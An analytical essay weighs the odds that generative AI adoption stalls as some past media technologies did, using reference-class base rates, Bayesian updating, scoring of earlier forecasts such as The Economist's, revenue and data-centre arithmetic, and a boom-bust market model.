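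People who expect a real stall point to subsidised prices, persistent errors and shallow use, but some of their best-known warnings are about investment or technical progress instead. In December 2025 Brian Kersmanc, a portfolio manager at the investment firm GQG Partners, described the boom to Fortune as the "dot-com era on steroids". He meant investment, and internet use kept growing after technology shares crashed in 2000. A crash could still reduce AI use if it ended the subsidies behind free versions. Other warnings, such as the Bloomberg Government opinion article *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (August 2025), claimed that the technology itself had stopped improving, but models have improved since. Use could still level off as they improve, because better accuracy saves little time when people still have to check the output.

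The remaining camp thinks media technologies are the wrong comparison. Some in it group AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer, nearly all of which succeeded. Chat assistants do resemble those technologies more than they resemble MiniDisc. But people usually call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread, so the group's success rate is subject to survivorship bias.

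The more radical version is that AI will soon do people's jobs itself, which no quadraphonic decoder could do. If it can, employers needn't train staff to use it, and new companies can be built around it, so adoption needn't wait for existing companies to change. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the main AI companies, expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable work within one to four years.

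The report treats capability, deployment and social change as separate stages, and AI researchers seem to expect long gaps between them. In a 2023 survey, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to take literally, especially because the later date had moved by 48 years since the previous survey. The two camps disagree about how much of the delay comes from the limits of the software and how much from rules and responsibilities that would remain with perfect software. Bick and colleagues suggest that liability may be one reason people use AI so little in some work involving care or safety, and a more capable model doesn't change who is liable.

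## How should past stalls change a forecast of generative AI's spread?

Past stalls are a good reason to doubt forecasts of generative AI's revenue and of the hours people will spend with it, but a much weaker reason to expect most users to leave. More than half of American adults already use it, and none of the 15 stalled technologies in the count of 22 reached that share within ten years of launch. But most forecasts since 2025 are about hours, money or one company's customers.

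### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of 339 AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours in 2030. A quarter of the experts expected 9 percent or less, and a quarter expected 30 percent or more. The median member of the public expected 10 percent.

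Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a play-money betting market on the same question, lists the panel's medians as 4 percent for 2025 and 8 percent for 2027. The bettors' median for 2030 is between 20 and 25 percent, but the market is tiny.

So far the panel's forecast is on track. A straight line from 4 percent at the end of 2025 to 8 percent at the end of 2027 passes through about 5.3 percent in August 2026, which is what the Harvard tracker found that month. The 18 percent for 2030 is harder to interpret because the researchers showed the experts a 2024 baseline of 2 percent, then revised it to 4.1 percent. An expert who reached 18 percent by assuming ninefold growth would have answered 37 percent from the later baseline.

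The same panel was too cautious about what AI could do. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems. That happened in November 2026, with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI's abilities can evidently advance years earlier than experts expect, even while its use at work grows about as fast as they forecast.

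| Forecast | What it measures | Target | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2025 | Intensity: share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | 8% in 2027, 18% in 2030 | 5.3% in August 2026 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | Reach of one use: adults who turn to AI for companionship daily | 15% in 2030 | 6% when the panel answered |
| OpenAI's user target | Reach of one product: weekly ChatGPT users | 1 billion by the end of 2025 | Still just short in July 2026 |
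| OpenAI's projection, April 2025 | One company's revenue | $129 billion in 2029 | $50 billion a year in November 2026 |
| OpenAI's target, October 2026 | One company's revenue | $70 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $50 billion a year in November 2026 |

The ChatGPT target comes from *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026). OpenAI missed the target date by at least seven months, but it exceeded the target number by September, when it reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Scored strictly by its date, the forecast was a miss, though a trivial one compared with IDC's forecast for virtual reality.

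Whether OpenAI's revenue is ahead or behind depends on which forecast it is compared with. In April 2025 Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, called the 2029 projection "fantasy" because revenue would have to double every year from less than $4 billion in 2024. At that pace, 2026 revenue would be about $16 billion. OpenAI is already selling at about three times that rate, so Battelle's scepticism looks wrong so far.

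OpenAI's newer revenue target looks unreachable. In October, the company told investors to expect annualised revenue of $70 billion by the end of the year, up from nearly $50 billion in September (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*). At the end of November it was still $50 billion, 20 percent less than the company had hoped for by then, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Sales would have to rise 40 percent in December to meet the target. Company insiders attributed the shortfall to customers not increasing their spending, after a disappointing response to GPT-6.2.

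Two flat months at one company don't show that the market has stalled. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 50 percent between the second and third quarters, and its rival Anthropic has been winning business customers from it. Newer projections are no more reliable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) calls the figure in its headline unverified.

### Updating the stall rate

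None of those forecasts is about the number of users, which is mostly what the count of 22 media technologies measured. Fifteen of the 22 stalled, and the corrected estimate was 16 in 24, or 67 percent. For a forecast of user numbers, that gives starting odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a stall.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise such a probability in the light of new evidence:

new odds of a stall = old odds × (share of stalls that fit the evidence / share of successes that fit it)

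More than half of American adults used generative AI within four years of ChatGPT's release. If half of the technologies that succeeded had spread that fast, but only a tenth of those that stalled, the odds of a stall would fall from 2:1 to 0.4:1, a 29 percent chance.

The real counts are less helpful because none of the 15 stalls reached half of adults or households within four years, and on a strict reading none of the seven successes did either. Even the DVD player took longer. Music streaming is the doubtful case, because free online radio already had a large audience by 2015.

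No stall or success in the count spread as fast as generative AI, so the raw formula divides zero by zero. Laplace's correction, which adds one imaginary case of each kind, gives 1/17 for stalls and 1/9 for successes. The odds of a stall then fall to 2 × (1/17) / (1/9) = 1.06 to 1, or a 51 percent chance. That drop comes entirely from having counted fewer successes than stalls, and the odds would have risen if the count had included more successes than stalls.

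Generative AI has also reached a third of Americans within ten years, an easier test that some earlier technologies passed. Among the technologies that stalled, only e-readers passed it. Among those that succeeded, DVD, HDTV and smart speakers did, and the compact disc and music streaming very probably did too. Video recorders did not, and there is no clear figure for stereo records.

| Evidence | Stalls that fit | Successes that fit | Chance of a stall after the update |
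|---|---|---|---|
| Half of adults within four years | 0 of 15 | 0 of 7 | 51%, but meaningless |
| The same, counting music streaming | 0 of 15 | 1 of 7 | 35% |
| A third of people within ten years | 1 of 15 | 5 of 7 | 26% |
| The same, counting only the three clear successes | 1 of 15 | 3 of 7 | 35% |

The estimate falls to about 15 percent if we add the six successes that the count left out, such as television and smartphones, and assume that five of them reached more than a third of Americans within ten years.

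I would not go that low... 

That figure is probably too low, because people can take up and drop a free service more casually than a DVD player. A fair reading of the counts is between one in four and one in three.

A generative AI stall would also have to differ from most past stalls, because the technology is already far above the one-fifth line and could become a niche product only by losing users. To count as a stall, its use would have to fall by a quarter from its peak, from 61.8 percent of adults in May 2026 to about 46 percent. Chat assistants could lose users to AI features inside other software, as e-readers lost them to phones and tablets, and surveys might miss some use of those features.

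### Hours and revenue could still fall short

The count treats a smart speaker in the kitchen as a success even if its owner only sets timers with it. It therefore can't help with a forecast of hours, and the panel's forecast of 18 percent needs much more than new users:

share of work hours = share of workers who use AI × share of their work time spent with it

In August 2026, 40.5 percent of American workers used AI, and they used it for 13 percent of their working time, so AI was in use for 5.3 percent of all working time. If every worker used AI as much as current users do, that share would rise only to 13 percent.

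| Workers who use AI | Share of their time needed to reach 18% | Hours in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 40.5% (August 2026) | 44% | 18 |
| 60% | 30% | 12 |
| 80% | 22.5% | 9 |
| 100% | 18% | 7 |

Average use stayed at about five hours a week per user until at least May 2026, and regular use is still uncommon. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a collection of crowd forecasts about work, estimates that 15 percent of workers used AI daily in May 2026, roughly a third of those who used it for their jobs at all. The panel's median forecast could prove right, but only if habits change in a way they had not by then. It could also prove wrong for a more encouraging reason, if people hand more whole tasks to AI agents.

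Revenue tracks the number of users even less closely, because most users pay nothing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year of value from generative AI on top of what they paid, up from $112 billion a year earlier. That is good evidence that people like the tools, but it doesn't show that they would pay $172 billion, or use the tools as much if companies charged for them.

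Spending on data centres implies a forecast of revenue. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. If half of this is for AI, the equipment lasts five years, and its cost is half of what customers pay, then one year's spending needs 370 / 5 / 0.5 = $148 billion of sales a year to pay for itself. Five such years of spending would need $740 billion of sales a year. OpenAI's $50 billion is about a third of the first figure and 7% of the second.

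All three assumptions are guesses, and halving the AI share would halve the answer. The companies may also be building more than they expect to need, if they think a shortage would cost them more than a surplus. Even so, the spending makes sense only if revenue grows several times over. Generative AI could keep a billion users and still stall relative to the forecasts of the people who paid for the data centres.

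### Scoring "easy come, easy go"

One forecast based on past stalls is now old enough to check. In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024), The Economist cited its estimate that six in ten technologies never recover from the trough of disillusionment, and concluded that "easy come, easy go" was a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle. It allowed that AI might still transform the world. Part of its evidence was that the share of American companies using AI to produce goods and services had fallen from 5.4 percent earlier that year to 4.8 percent, as EM360Tech also reported.

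The comparison with later figures needs care, because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025.

| Date | Firms asked about | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| August 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.8% |
| December 2024 | Producing goods or services | 5.7% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | Just under 10% |
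| December 2025 | Any business function | About 18% |
| Early 2026 | Any business function | 20% |

The 2023 and December 2024 figures come from Slashdot, a technology news site. The share had doubled by the last survey with the old wording, then jumped from 10 to 18 percent when the question changed. If the new question caused that whole jump, 20 percent is equivalent to about 11 percent on the old one, and use has grown about 2.3 times since the article. If it caused none of the jump, use has more than quadrupled, from 4.8 to 20 percent.

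Businesses therefore took up generative AI and, so far, have kept using it. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* (November 2025) estimated that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11 percent. But the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks workers themselves, found use at work rising that autumn.

A common way to score a probability forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25. A forecast that gave a 60 percent chance of no recovery gave recovery 40 percent, so if AI has recovered, it scores (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. That is worse than a 50 percent forecast would score, but not terrible. The score could change, because use of AI could still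 fall.

The bigger mistake was comparing generative AI with technologies in the trough, many of which had barely reached anyone. About a third of American workers were already using generative AI in August 2024. The Economist couldn't have known that, because the first national survey of use took place that month, and Bick, Blandin and Deming presented its results in September (*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, 2025).

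### Can anyone pick a class to suit a conclusion?

The Economist's choice was reasonable given what it knew, but someone else could just as reasonably have chosen a class of past cases that led to the opposite forecast. Critics of forecasting from past cases say this makes the method worthless. For generative AI, the available classes can support almost any forecast.

| Reference class | Chance of failure | Had its members reached as many people as generative AI? |
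|---|---|---|
| New media formats and devices | 67% | Almost none had |
| Technologies in the trough of disillusionment | 60% | Many had reached hardly anyone |
| Broad media ideas, judged in 2026 | 37% | Some had |
| Media products whose sales slumped after take-off | 31% | Closer: about a third of homes |
| Media technologies that passed a third of people | 26% | Closer: a third or more |
| General-purpose technologies such as electricity | Near 0% | Yes, but people choose the members afterwards |

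Reporting the rates from several reference classes is more honest than quoting one, but a range of 0 to 67 percent is too wide to be much of a forecast. Averaging the six rates gives 37 percent and stops anyone from choosing an extreme. However, the classes define failure differently, several draw on the same technologies, and most omit obscure failures because nobody recorded them. Murphy and colleagues also point out that pooling well-calibrated forecasts, in which events given a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time, can produce one that is not well calibrated.

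A better approach is to state the rule for choosing past cases before counting them. For example, the rule might include every media technology that reached a third of adults and record whether its use fell by a quarter within ten years of launch. A forecaster who writes that down can't drop e-readers after seeing that they undermine the result. The forecaster will already know how many people use AI, which is legitimate information about the new case, but the choice of rule must not depend on how the old cases ended.

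Matching on the stage reached is the condition I would insist on...

It removes the top two rows of the table, which provide most of the reason to expect people to abandon AI. It also removes the bottom row, unless someone can list the technologies that promoters called general-purpose in advance, including those that failed.

One objection is that no reference class fits generative AI. Vartanova and colleagues note that forecasts are most valuable when a product is new, which is also when forecasters lack a comparable product. None of the technologies in the 22 cases could write software or answer a medical question. This is a reason to treat the estimate as uncertain, but not to replace it with the promoters' forecast, since the Picturephone's promoters also thought it had no precedent.

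### How accurate is forecasting by analogy?

The evidence on what researchers call "guessing by analogy" is thin and not very favorable. Reviewing earlier work, Vartanova and colleagues found two recurring weaknesses, unclear rules for choosing the analogue and missing data on products that failed. In their own test of 65 products, the crudest version, which predicted that each product would have the average ownership of the other 64, did worst.

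In a similar test, the forecast for each of the 22 media technologies is the stall rate of the other 21. The average squared error is 0.24, against 0.25 for always forecasting a 50% chance. A base rate of about two in three therefore gives very little information about any single case, even when the rate is right.

Splitting the technologies into those with at least five of the eight obstacles and those with fewer, then forecasting each from the others in its group, cuts the error to 0.17. This overstates the method's accuracy, because the cut-off of five came from looking at the outcomes. Analogy worked best in Baek and colleagues' COVID-19 forecasts, but they could draw on many finished epidemics of the same disease, and generative AI has no comparable set of finished cases.

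Forecasts made by other methods don't have a proven record either. Sarma and colleagues found that AI forecasting has too few settled predictions to show whose methods work, and that rewording a question can shift expert estimates by 10 to 15 years.

### A model of booms and busts

All these methods treat the ceiling on use as a fixed number that a forecaster has to guess. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) instead lets the ceiling change. An "AI winter" is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply, as happened in the 1970s and 1990s.

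Their model starts with ten technologies in a network, each linked to about five others. Each technology grows along an S-curve towards a ceiling, which rises when the technology's neighbours are more developed than it is. Better chips, for example, raise the ceiling for chatbots. In this part of the model, growth can level off and start again but never reverse.

The second part describes the market for a single product, where x is supply, y is demand and z is investment:

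change in supply = bz − dx

change in demand = ry(1 − y/u) − axy

change in investment = axy − cz

Each unit of investment adds b units of supply, which wears out at rate d. Demand recovers towards its ceiling u at rate r, and sales (axy) use it up. Sales also attract new investment, which fades at rate c.

With every constant except b set to 1, the market settles into a steady state if b is below about 5.4 and keeps swinging if b is higher. In the swings, heavy investment produces a glut, the glut uses up demand, and sales and investment drop. Supply then decays until demand has recovered, and the cycle starts again.

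Roman and Bertolotti then join the two parts, so that a swing in one technology affects its neighbours. When investment or the spread between technologies is too strong, the swings become chaotic, with booms and busts of irregular size and timing. The combined model reproduces the pattern in 6.1 million sales of NFTs, tradeable certificates for digital items, between 2017 and 2021. The researchers conclude that overinvestment could bring a new AI winter, and suggest that governments restrain investment in booms and provide funding in slumps.

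In the model, rapid spread can itself cause a bust, which the Bass curve cannot represent. The model can't be used to estimate the probability or date of an AI bust, because nobody has measured its constants for AI. Its match to NFT sales is also weak evidence that it applies to AI, since people bought NFTs largely to resell them, while people use chatbots to get things done.

In the model, a bust is a fall in sales and investment, and people may keep using the technology despite it. According to The Economist's 2024 article, 135 large internet companies failed after the crash of 2000, but by then telecoms firms had laid the cables that later carried the internet. The model is therefore a reason to widen the range around forecasts of generative AI revenue and data-centre spending, but it has much less bearing on how many people will be using AI in 2032.
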